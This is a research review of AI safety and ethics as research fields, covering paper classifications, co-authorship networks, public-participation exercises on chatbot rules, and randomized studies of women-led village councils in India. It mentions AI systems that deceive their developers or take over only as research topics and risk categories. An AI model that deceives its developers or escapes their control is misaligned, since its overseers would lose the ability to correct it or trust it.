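Silva and Oduro checked their labels by having a model from a different company classify a sample of the papers again. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper mentioned harm to people. They also agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was important enough to a paper for it to stay in the study. These results are less alike than they look, because two models can agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

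κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For mentions of harm, chance would produce agreement about 50% of the time, so κ was (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which is fairly good. Most papers passed the test of importance, so chance agreement on it was about 72% and κ was only 0.46. The total number of safety papers is therefore less certain than the share that mention harm.

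One of the researchers also settled 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the original label in 96 (73%). Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared are still in the data.

The definitions matter more than these errors. The ethics class consisted of research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, so its papers were bound to mention such harms more often. In safety papers, a reference to catastrophic risk or "harmful content" did not count as mentioning harm to people. A paper on stopping chatbots from helping someone start a pandemic could therefore be counted among the 89% of safety papers said to mention no such harm. The gap between 11% and 78% is probably real, but the coding rules make it look bigger.

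The finding on race has a similar problem. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly to match the definition in most AI companies' safety frameworks, which set no threshold for discrimination (Silva and Oduro name Nvidia's and Cohere's as exceptions). Under this definition, most research on social bias in language models counts as ethics. They acknowledge that the absence of race from safety is therefore partly "true by construction".

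To get around this, they looked at all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their class, and found that only three described racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others found that toxicity filters or alignment training, which are safety tools, worked badly for speakers of African American English. These papers are the best evidence of a real blind spot, because they concern side effects of the safety field's methods but their authors presented them as ethics.

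The count of 28 papers on catastrophic risks probably understates the field's interest in them. Each paper was counted under one main subject, so a paper on tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a pathogen might appear under red-teaming. The study also left out workshops, preprints and company reports. This omission matters a great deal because the AI safety community, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes, has built its own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. The study covered only titles and abstracts, so it also missed any discussion of race or catastrophe that appeared only in the body of a paper.

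Silva and Oduro argue that safety researchers overlook racial harm because their field inherited an idea of humanity that excludes Black people. Their data fit this explanation but also fit more ordinary ones. For example, machine-learning conferences may favour results that researchers can measure on a model. About 9% of the safety and ethics papers at the three ethics conferences focused on race, compared with 0.9% at the four machine-learning conferences. The growth of safety research did not obviously displace research on race, since the number of race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, slightly faster than the conferences grew. The study has no data on who wrote the papers, so it cannot show whether different researchers would publish something else.

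### Separate circles of co-authors

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences, and labelled each author as a safety or ethics researcher by the keywords in their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were between two people with the same label, compared with about 50% if they had chosen co-authors at random.

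This separation is substantial, but 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The 83% appears to cover only collaborations that Roytburg and Miller could classify as safety with safety, ethics with ethics, or safety with ethics, because their separate figures for the two fields (73.5% and 68.2%) combine to exactly that total. It therefore gives little information about authors who fall between the two fields.

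Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 1% were still on 53% of the chains. Most of this dependence therefore arises because some people across the whole network have far more co-authors than others, and it has little to do with a split between safety and ethics.

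Roytburg and Miller also define safety much more broadly than Silva and Oduro do. Of 1,882 papers that both studies covered and Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27% in their safety class. Both teams agree that safety and ethics are largely separate, but they place the boundary differently.

A panel organiser who asks safety researchers to recommend colleagues will mostly hear about other safety researchers. The same would be true in any speciality, even without hostility between the fields, because people write papers with others who work on the same problems.

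### A community with its own culture

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues that first appeared in 2023, offers one explanation of how safety researchers come to share priorities. It treats them as an epistemic community, a network of people who share beliefs about what matters and how to establish what is true. It traces the community to effective altruism and the study of existential risk, and describes four ways its ideas develop and spread: careers advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research, this ensures that they keep contributing to the global debate.

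Funding also connects the community's members. Silva and Oduro cite Ahmed and colleagues' observation that these members have overlapping funders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights another finding by Ahmed and colleagues, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and warns of a monoculture.

If Ahmed and colleagues are right, recruiting from new groups could change priorities less than reformers hope. A student in Nairobi who takes careers advice from the community, learns its arguments on its forums and applies to its funders may end up with much the same research agenda as a student in Berkeley. Someone who arrives mid-career from public health or labour law, with colleagues and funding from elsewhere, seems more likely to keep a different one. This is only a hypothesis, since an ethnography can describe how ideas spread but can't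 measure how much those ideas affect anyone's choice of topic.

### Race, gender and research topics

Studies outside AI find that researchers' identities correlate with the topics they study. The largest, *Intersectional inequalities in science* (Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues, 2022), analysed 5.4 million articles published between 2008 and 2019 by 1.6 million first authors at American institutions.

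The articles did not list authors' race or gender, so Kozlowski and colleagues estimated both from names. They inferred gender from first names and used census data on surnames for race. If 70% of Americans with a certain surname were Black and 30% were white, an article by someone with that surname counted as 0.7 of an article by a Black author and 0.3 of one by a white author. They then used software to sort articles in health and the social sciences into several hundred topics, based on which words tended to appear together.

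Black authors were overrepresented in research on racial discrimination, African American culture and health disparities. Latino authors were overrepresented in research on immigrants and political identity, and women in research on gender-based violence, pregnancy and nursing. White authors were spread most evenly across topics, partly because they were the majority.

Kozlowski and colleagues then estimated what American science would have produced over 40 years if its authors had matched the 2010 population. There would have been:

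- 29% more articles on public health
- 26% more on gender-based violence
- 25% more on gynaecology
- 20% more on immigrants and minorities
- 18% more on mental health

They call this scenario coarse. It assumes that the missing researchers would have chosen topics in the same proportions as the women and minority researchers who did build careers in science. But people who succeed against the odds may be unusual, and some may have chosen these topics because other fields were less welcoming. Estimating race from surnames, on the other hand, probably makes the differences between groups look smaller than they are, because many Black and white Americans share surnames.

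### Women inventors and women's health

Patents provide a more specific test, because it is often clear whom a medical invention is for. In *Who do we invent for?*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) studied American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. They ran the text of 441,504 patents through National Library of Medicine software that identifies whether a document has a female or male focus (Koning, *Too few women get to invent*, The Conversation).

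*Fewer women receiving biomedical patents means fewer inventions to treat women* (2021) found that patents by all-female teams were 35% more likely than those by all-male teams to focus on women's health. The difference was 18% for mostly female teams. The researchers estimated that about 6,500 inventions for women were missing because so few inventors were female. The difference held over decades and across research areas, so differences in the fields men and women work in cannot fully explain it.

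McGill University's *Patently harmful* reports that female inventors were also more likely to adapt treatments for heart attacks, diabetes and strokes to women's needs, and to test whether an invention affected men and women differently. An AI safety team might benefit similarly from a new member who asked whether its safeguards worked equally well for everyone, even if the team's topic stayed the same.

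A difference of 35% is small in absolute terms when it applies to an uncommon choice. Suppose that 10% of the men in a field of 1,000 researchers work on a neglected topic, and that women are 35% more likely to do so, so 13.5% of them do. If a quarter of the researchers are women, about 109 people work on the topic. If half are women, about 118 do. Doubling women's share of the field therefore increases the number of people working on the topic by only about 8%.

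In the World Economic Forum's *A lack of female scientists means fewer medical treatments for women* (2022), Koning says that many women with great ideas are left out when inventions go to market. If so, the full benefit of bringing women into research would depend on investors and companies also taking up their ideas.

### Which topics get money

If funders reject the topics that newcomers propose, recruiting more newcomers will have little effect on what gets studied. *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) examined this at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It analysed 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015 for a type of grant that lets scientists choose their own subject. White scientists won funding for 17.7% of their applications and Black scientists for 10.7%.

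Hoppe and colleagues used software to sort the applications into 150 topics by their wording. Eight topics accounted for 37.5% of the applications from Black scientists. These topics tended to concern health disparities and work with patients, and six of the eight had below-average success rates regardless of who applied.

Most of the disadvantage Black scientists faced in funding had causes other than topic choice. Reviewers first decide which applications to discuss. At that stage, Black scientists' applications were 8.6 percentage points less likely to advance, after controls for factors such as career stage, past grants and institution. Controlling for topic as well reduced the gap only to 8.2 points. Among the applications that reviewers did discuss, controlling for topic reduced the funding gap from 3.2 points to 2.5. The paper's summary attributes more than 20% of the funding gap to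 topic choice, but that figure applies only to this last stage.

Hoppe and colleagues suspected that reviewers undervalued certain topics, and found that papers from the least successful topics were typically more influential than papers from the most successful ones. But Michael Lauer, who co-authored that study, later led a reanalysis that pointed to a different cause. *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) examined 96,697 first-time applications and found that reviewers treated the topics Black scientists preferred about as well as any others.

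Lauer and colleagues traced the difference to the NIH's structure. The NIH is divided into institutes with separate budgets, and an application competes only against others sent to the same institute. The National Eye Institute received fewer than 1% of its applications from Black scientists and funded 15.5% of all its applications. The institute for minority health received 15% of its applications from Black scientists and funded 6.2% of all its applications. After accounting for each institute's success rate, Lauer and colleagues no longer detected an effect of topic on an application's chances. Black scientists were still less likely to win funding, so the differences between institutes do not explain the whole gap.

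This reanalysis matters for panel composition rules. If reviewers had been biased against certain topics, more diverse panels might have helped. But if the problem was that some institutes had too little money for the applications they received, it was up to whoever set the budgets to fix it. Similarly, an AI safety funder could appoint a diverse panel to judge proposals on labour conditions or minority languages and still fund very few of them because it had budgeted little for those subjects.

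### Would the pattern carry over to AI safety?

The studies of medicine and social science mostly found links between identity and topic where the topic concerned the researchers' own group. Some AI risks also concern particular groups. A researcher who speaks Yoruba has an obvious reason to test whether a chatbot's safeguards work in Yoruba, and a Black researcher may be quicker to check whether a toxicity filter penalises African American English. Race or gender seems less likely to affect someone's interest in whether models deceive their developers, so the pattern should carry over better to AI safety in the broad sense than in the narrow one.

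Broader recruitment can change what gets studied only if researchers are also free to act on their interests. The NIH applicants chose their own subjects, but the UK institute's Alignment Project accepts only work on misalignment, and MATS fellows choose from projects that mentors offer. New recruits to programmes like these two could have very different priorities without changing the topics studied.

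As with the interests of MATS applicants, an apparent gender or race difference may come from discipline. The patent study partly addressed this by comparing men and women within the same research areas. A similar study of AI safety could combine Silva and Oduro's classification of papers with authors' self-reported gender, nationality and training.

Even a clear link between researchers' identity and their topics would not show how people behave on panels, where they rank other people's projects instead of choosing their own. The publication studies also compare people who chose their own careers, so they can't separate the effect of identity from everything else that led to those choices. Randomly reserved seats in government provide a better test of cause and effect, but they don't involve research.

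## Members of the public asked to set AI priorities: trials and results

Since 2023, AI companies and nonprofits have run trials in which members of the public say what would make AI safe or how chatbots should behave. In most trials participants can add their own concerns, and in some a company has agreed in advance to respond, so the trials also test whether companies act on what the public says. Companies have changed some of their models' rules in response, but there is little sign that participants have influenced which risks researchers study.

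### Ranking risks two at a time

In June 2023 a small American nonprofit asked 1,000 people to rank priorities for AI safety. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant that it would meet some of the participants and respond to the results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the method:

1. The organisers recruited a sample that matched the American population by age, gender, income and region.
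2. They wrote 92 "seed" statements about what people might want to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public".
3. A website called All Our Ideas showed participants two statements at a time and asked which they preferred.
4. Participants could add statements. After moderation, 44 of these joined the pool, for a total of 136.
5. The website ranked the statements by how often they won.

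The five highest-ranked statements all came from participants.

| Statement, in brief | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI systems and don't rely too heavily on what they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| Controls check facts, detect hate speech and violence, and block answers to harmful questions | 64 |
| AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 |
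| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |

The organisers describe the score as the ratio of a statement's wins to its losses, but numbers like these make sense only as percentages:

score = 100 × wins / (wins + losses)

A statement that won 134 of its 200 comparisons would score 67. The 136 statements make 9,180 possible pairs, so each participant saw only a small fraction of them. The ranking therefore combines votes from people who judged different pairs.

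Choosing between two statements is much easier than putting 136 in order, but a statement's score depends on what else is in the pool. Suppose there are only three statements: stop scams, protect jobs and ban AI. Stopping scams beats protecting jobs by 55% to 45% and beats banning AI by 60% to 40%. Protecting jobs beats banning AI by 80% to 20%. If each pair comes up equally often, the scores are:

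| Statement | Score with all three | Score without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Protect jobs | 62.5 | 45 |
| Stop scams | 57.5 | 55 |
| Ban AI | 30 | Removed |

Protecting jobs ranks first in the full pool, although most voters prefer stopping scams. If the organisers remove the ban from the pool, the order reverses. The Collective Intelligence Project did remove statements it considered impossible to act on, including one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. Removing one statement from a pool of 136 would seldom matter much, but removing every statement that opposed AI could.

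*AI Risk Prioritization*, by Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind All Our Ideas, concludes that the public expanded the experts' agenda instead of merely approving it. Participants wrote all five of the top statements, which is unlikely to be luck. If all 136 statements had been equally likely to reach the top five, the chance of this happening would have been about 0.3%. However, some of the five may have done well because they were vague or combined several concerns. For example, hardly anyone would vote against AI that helps people, but that goal is too vague for a research director to turn into a project.

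The organisers grouped the statements into 15 categories, which makes the ranking more informative. The top three were oversight, public understanding and governance, which all concern how society handles risks in general. Among specific risks, misuse ranked first, inaccurate or unreliable models second, and "advanced AI", which included systems taking over, third. All three ranked above diversity and inclusion, and above social and economic effects such as job losses. The exercise does not support reformers who expect the public to put present-day discrimination ahead of loss of control, although the averages depend partly on how the organisers worded and sorted the statements.

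The organisers had planned to find risks for which researchers could develop tests, but the public's interest in governance led them to widen their recommendations. They still proposed tests of overreliance, such as measuring how often users accept false information from a chatbot. Six participants discussed the findings with OpenAI. One feared that AI would make people stop thinking independently, just as satellite navigation has made them stop memorising routes.

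In its published response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed "more thorough evaluation" and pointed to work already under way, but it named no new test, budget or deadline.

### Public principles for a chatbot

Anthropic's experiment later in 2023 gave participants a more direct route to influence. The company's Constitutional AI method trains a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults helped write one. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing or merging duplicates and rejecting those that were irrelevant, offensive or unintelligible.

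Software called Polis then divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. To choose principles that both groups supported, the researchers multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72, just below the researchers' cut-off of 0.723. A statement supported by 98% of the larger group but only half of the smaller one would score 0.49, even though about 81% of all participants would agree with it.

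*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, considers the approach more democratic than ordinary training but warns that it is still a kind of majority rule. The cut-off is stricter than a simple majority, because a principle needed the agreement of at least 72% of each group to pass. But it protects only minorities that vote differently enough for the software to recognise them as a group. If blind users made up 5% of both groups, their unanimous opposition would lower each group's agreement by only five percentage points.

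About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and its principles more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who tried both rated them similarly helpful and harmless. The model with the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine characteristics tested, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. It was also more likely to decline to give political opinions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. These differences fit the public's preference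 for objectivity, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

Anthropic did not replace its commercial models with the experimental one, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. This is one of the clearest cases of public input changing the rules of a widely used model, although it was one principle out of dozens.

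### Which disagreements led OpenAI to edit its rules

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution, the Model Spec, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies with about 1,000 people that informed some edits, though the company cautioned that the studies did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a larger effort that August, with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya.

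OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each participant read between five and 20 of them, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. Where its rankings differed most from the participants', researchers drafted changes to the Model Spec, some by hand and some with another AI model. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt.

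The participants and the AI model agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI presents this as evidence that people largely accept the rules in its Model Spec, but acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted them. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec itself.

Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, reproduces three of OpenAI's decisions.

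| What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Declined | Risk of political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Need for more research and safeguards |

OpenAI had good reason to decline the second request. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a tailored political message might look harmless in a single conversation. The danger comes from sending tailored messages to millions of voters, which the exercise did not ask participants to consider.

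In January 2026 OpenAI released a dataset built from the same participants' views. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 criteria for good and bad responses to 986 prompts. To test the criteria, they asked 982 people, most of them from the original study, to rank new responses. A little over 60% of the time, people preferred the response that better met the criteria, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI describes the criteria as a tool for diagnosing how models behave, not as rules for models to follow.

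The dataset also shows how summarising can remove minority views. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asked for relevant Islamic context, while another asked the model to avoid religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The short version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt and omits both requests. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects participants' dominant perspectives.

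Google DeepMind tried to avoid this problem by starting with people who might be outnumbered in a general sample. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held discussions about language model outputs with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. They conclude that such discussions are a valuable way to learn what these groups want from AI. This finding is about how to collect views, so a company would still have to decide what to do when the groups disagreed with each other or with the majority.

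### A panel chosen by lottery

The People's Panel on AI brought members of the public to London during the week of the Bletchley summit. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, organised it with money from the Mozilla Foundation and two research bodies at Cambridge. The organisers selected members by lottery to reflect the wider population. Twelve people attended the first online meeting, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI*, though the group counted 11 in a later account.

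A panel this small can include people from varied backgrounds but can't closely resemble the population. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a plain lottery for 11 seats has a 57% chance of choosing nobody from it. Quotas can guarantee seats for only a few such groups.

The members began with a two-hour introduction on Zoom and then spent four days in London, where they attended sessions of the AI Fringe, questioned expert witnesses, tried generative AI tools and talked one-to-one with scientists. On the fourth day, they presented seven recommendations to an audience from government, industry, universities and civil society. One called for a safe transition for workers whose jobs AI changes, with proposals on training and taxes. This recommendation was much more specific than the winning statements in the American ranking exercise, perhaps because the members had four days to discuss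 what they wanted.

Connected by Data (2024) says the panel proved that the public can understand AI quickly and at relatively little cost. Its evidence is mainly testimony from members, organisers and impressed attendees. One member, Janet, recalled waking at 3 a.m. to write down questions for the next day. When a speaker suggested that ordinary citizens could not understand AI, she thought the panel could still ask what value the technology had and whether society wanted it. Her answer is a good one for questions of value, but it does not show that the panel could judge technical questions, such as whether a safeguard works.

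The panel also had an independent evaluation, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, which paid for it, had supported the panel and sat on its advisory group. A funder with no stake in the result would have made the evaluation more convincing.

The members could not have influenced the Bletchley summit, because it ended the day before they presented their recommendations. Afterwards, the panel led mostly to invitations for its members to speak and advise. The AI Fringe report included a section on them alongside those on industry, academia and civil society. Two members spoke at an industry conference in December 2023, and three took part in a session with representatives of 11 businesses. Connected by Data said it was exploring ways to sustain and extend the panel's work, and invited offers of support.

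The panel led to one longer arrangement. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* explains that the panel's success won the group a commission to run a six-member public panel for a British research programme, which lasted until March 2025. The new panel's advice had at least one visible result, the decision to publish an evidence review as an online comic, according to the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*. The comic may help more people read the research, but it did not change what the researchers studied.

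Other developments are harder to attribute to the People's Panel. In 2026 the UK Government Digital Service convened an advisory panel on responsible AI, chaired by Jeni Tennison, the head of Connected by Data. *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) describes its members as public servants, company representatives, academics and campaigners. They are experts and stakeholders, not citizens chosen by lottery, and there is no evidence that the People's Panel led to the advisory panel's creation.

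### Rules are easier to change than research agendas

The exercises with the clearest results concerned how a model should behave, while those that asked about wider priorities had weaker effects.

| Exercise | What participants judged | Traceable result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | Priorities for making AI safe | OpenAI's agreement that overreliance needs better tests | No identified rule or project |
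| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | Principles for a chatbot | An experimental model and a principle on disability rights | A model's rules |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Responses to difficult prompts | Clearer wording on political content | A model's rules |
| People's Panel, 2023 | AI policy in general | A new advisory panel and a comic | How researchers consult and communicate |

Companies already revise their models' rules regularly, so adding a sentence takes little extra work. A new line of research needs staff and computing time, which the company must usually take from something else. Suppose a safety team can develop ten tests a year and has already chosen them. If the public asks for a test of overreliance, the team must drop one of its ten or hire more people. It can accept a principle about disabled users without doing either.

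Participants in the model exercises also could not redirect research. They could tell a chatbot to be impartial, but they could not tell Anthropic to spend more on studying deception or less on studying bias. Huang and colleagues excluded the idea that AI should report illegal activity from the constitution because it would have required changes beyond the model's principles.

These trials show that ordinary people can produce usable rules and, with enough time, policy recommendations. They don't test whether people would choose good research projects, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if a safety institute gave the public control of part of its budget.

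### Who asks and who answers

Organisers influence the results before anyone votes. In the 2023 ranking exercise, the Collective Intelligence Project wrote two-thirds of the statements. Huang and colleagues wrote only 21, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. They included these examples because people in their pilot studies were often confused without any. They argue that the examples had little effect on the final pool of 275, because later participants were less likely to see them. But participants also learn from examples what sort of answer the organisers want, so someone who sees only statements about a chatbot's manners may not think to ask who should own it.

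OpenAI's participants had less freedom to raise their own topics than members of the People's Panel did, because the company chose both the prompts and the responses. OpenAI acknowledges that this shaped the feedback. The People's Panel members could question experts and write their own recommendations, although they mostly heard about the topics on the AI Fringe's programme.

Governments face the same problem when they choose a panel's subject, because a panel can answer its question carefully and still leave out the issue that matters most. In June 2026, about 120 British people chosen by lottery discussed digital identity. Purser (2026) argues in *Beyond Digital ID* that the deeper questions concern consent, how organisations join up personal data, and who controls it, and that these deserve similar panels.

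Each exercise also excluded some people. Huang and colleagues screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because such participants had produced poor data in a pilot. The screening probably improved the statements, but people who have never used a chatbot may still lose a job or a benefit because of an algorithm. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region but not by race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. OpenAI required participants to read English, which excludes most people in several of the countries it recruited from.

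Self-selection increases as participation takes more time. The Collective Intelligence Project chose its six discussion participants from the first few people who volunteered, after short interviews to check that they were serious. A lottery does not remove this problem, because people can refuse the invitation, and spending four days in London is hard for someone with young children.

Experienced participants also tend to return. The research programme's public panel recruited people who had already taken part in public engagement, including former members of the People's Panel. In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), the panel members describe themselves as "experts in our own lives". Their experience probably made them more effective but less like people who had never been invited to take part.

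### Does participation provide cover?

Critics have long argued that public consultation helps justify decisions already made. A company can invite suggestions, adopt those that suit it and present its policy as the public's choice. Such an exercise would rank low on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, even if the participants enjoyed it and the organisers were sincere.

OpenAI's three documented decisions on its Model Spec fit this charge well. The company adopted one change that was consistent with its existing rules, declined a request that conflicted with them, and postponed a change on erotica even though public support matched what it already intended. The public did not overrule OpenAI in any of these cases. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, also notes that the final decision stayed with the company.

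But a sincere consultation would also produce only small changes if OpenAI's rules were already close to what most people wanted. The company published the participants' answers for other researchers to analyse and described popular requests that it had turned down, which would be strange if it wanted only to deflect criticism. It lists the legitimacy of its largely automated process among the exercise's limitations. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

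The organisers outside the companies have different replies. The Collective Intelligence Project agrees that public input must be tied to actual decisions, and chose to work with OpenAI partly for that reason. Connected by Data suggests that people who say the public can't understand AI may be reluctant to give up power. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection that nobody will act on what the public recommends.

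Connected by Data also accepts that a panel held alongside a summit may influence policymakers without making decisions. *Let's give people power over AI*, by its leaders Tennison and Davies, goes further and argues that decisions about AI in workplaces and communities should include everyone. There was less risk that the government would use the People's Panel to deflect criticism, because the government did not run it. For the same reason, no minister had promised to answer its recommendations.

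A host could reduce the suspicion by making a commitment before it knows the results. For example, a safety institute could set aside 5% of its testing budget for the topics a public panel ranked highest that also passed a feasibility check. Observers could compare the panel's list with the institute's spending a year later. OpenAI made a weaker promise in 2023, to "consider and respond to" the findings, which it could keep without funding any new tests.

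## Experiments on representation in government and science

The strongest evidence on whether new decision-makers make different decisions comes from outside AI. India has randomly selected which village councils must have a female head, and Italy and Spain have randomly selected which professors judge applications for promotion. Because the selection was random, researchers can study how these decision-makers affected the decisions. Health research has no comparable lottery, but patients have helped choose its questions for two decades, long enough for researchers to check which questions were funded.

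### Village councils in India

In the early 1990s an amendment to India's constitution gave village councils more control over public spending and reserved a third of their seats, and a third of council head posts, for women. Each council serves about 10,000 people in several villages and looks after roads, water supplies and public buildings. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) covers 161 councils in Birbhum, a district of West Bengal, and 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a much poorer district of Rajasthan.

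In West Bengal, officials listed the councils by serial number and reserved the top post in every third one, starting with the first. The serial numbers predated the reform and were unrelated to what villagers wanted, so the selection was effectively random.

Random selection makes councils with and without a reservation alike on average in every other way, so any difference in spending larger than chance would produce must come from the reservation. Without a lottery, researchers would have to compare councils whose voters chose a woman with councils whose voters chose a man. If the councils led by women had more wells, the women might have built them, or villages that badly needed wells might have been readier to elect a woman. A survey can show that women want wells more than men do, but not that a woman in office would build them.

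Chattopadhyay and Duflo measured what men and women wanted by recording the formal requests villagers had made to their councils in the previous six months. In West Bengal, drinking water accounted for 31% of women's requests for public works and 17% of men's. Women there also asked about roads more often than men did (31% against 25%), and they supplied most of the labour for road building. In Rajasthan, women again asked about water more often than men did, but they asked about roads less often (13% against 23%). Men there travelled further to look for work.

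| Outcome | Reserved councils | Other councils | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal: water facilities built or repaired per village | 23.8 | 14.7 | +9.1 (1.2 to 17.0) |
| West Bengal: villages with roads in good condition | 41% | 23% | +18 points (6 to 30) |
| West Bengal: councils with an informal school | 67% | 82% | −16 points (−30 to −2) |
| Rajasthan: water facilities built or repaired per hamlet | 7.3 | 4.7 | +2.6 (0.8 to 4.5) |
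| Rajasthan: hamlets with roads in good condition | 90% | 98% | −8 points (−16 to 0) |

The results for roads are the most persuasive. Under female heads, roads were better in the state where women asked for them more than men did, and worse in the state where women asked for them less. If female heads had simply worked harder, roads should have been better in both states. Irrigation was an exception. Men in West Bengal asked for it far more often than women did, yet councils led by women did not build detectably less of it.

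Reserving ordinary council seats for women had achieved less. West Bengal reserved a third of seats in 1993, and women became 36% of councillors, but only 196 of 3,324 councils then chose a woman as head. The head has one vote and no veto, but is the only member with a full-time post. Chattopadhyay and Duflo describe the role as the only one on the council with effective power.

The women who won reserved posts were also younger, poorer and less educated than male heads, and none had been head before. Chattopadhyay and Duflo tested whether inexperience explained the results by comparing these women with heads of unreserved councils where the previous head could not stand again, so that everyone was new to the post. They tested whether poverty explained the results by looking only at councils reserved for disadvantaged castes and tribes, where male and female heads had similar wealth. The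 differences in spending remained about as large in both comparisons, although with fewer councils the result for water was no longer statistically significant on its own.

Female heads did not respond more than male heads to the specific complaints of women in their own villages. Chattopadhyay and Duflo conclude that the female heads followed their own preferences, which resembled those of other women. Descriptive representation led to substantive representation here because the leaders shared other women's concerns.

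### Larger samples, weaker results

The Indian result has not held up everywhere. Green, Singh and Sood's *New Evidence on the Effects of Randomly Assigned Reservations for Women Leaders* examines 4,351 councils across Rajasthan, where lotteries in 2005 and 2010 decided which top posts to reserve for women. It counts projects from 2011 to 2014 under a national scheme that guarantees rural households paid work building local infrastructure.

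Councils with no reservation in either year averaged 51.6 projects. Reservation in 2010 lowered the average by an estimated 0.9 projects, with a 95% interval from 4.3 fewer to 2.6 more. Water conservation projects averaged 5.8, and the effect of the 2010 reservation on that number was somewhere between an 8% fall and a 9% rise. Chattopadhyay and Duflo had found 56% more water facilities in Rajasthan's reserved councils. Green and colleagues also found no effect when they compared councils reserved for women four times in a row with councils never reserved in that period.

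The two studies measured somewhat different things. Chattopadhyay and Duflo asked villagers about wells and pumps, while Green and colleagues used official records of a scheme in which much of the water work serves farming. The earlier Rajasthan sample was also small and came from villages where a local charity worked. Still, the much larger study by Green and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that a female head usually changes a council's spending.

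Green and colleagues describe the rest of the literature as deeply divided. A study of 106 councils in southern India found that women gave water and sanitation higher priority than men did, but that reservation had no effect on water or sanitation. By contrast, *Can Political Reservations Empower Women and Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Paul, Nagarajan and Deininger, 2012) used data from across India and found lasting effects on whether people raised problems with local authorities and on how women divided their time between housework and paid work.

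The results may be weak because many of the women did not govern. For *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies*, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood (2026) telephoned about 1,000 council heads in Rajasthan in 2024. In posts reserved for women, 9% of calls reached the elected head and male relatives answered 85%. In unreserved posts, 76% of calls reached the head. A gap this large suggests that many of these men run the councils, though answering the phone doesn't prove it. In the city of Jaipur, 32% of calls to women in reserved posts reached them.

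Members of AI panels can also hold seats in name only, though probably not because their husbands answer for them. An official may read out a ministry's position, or a delivery rider may have no time to read a 300-page draft that full-time researchers have already agreed on.

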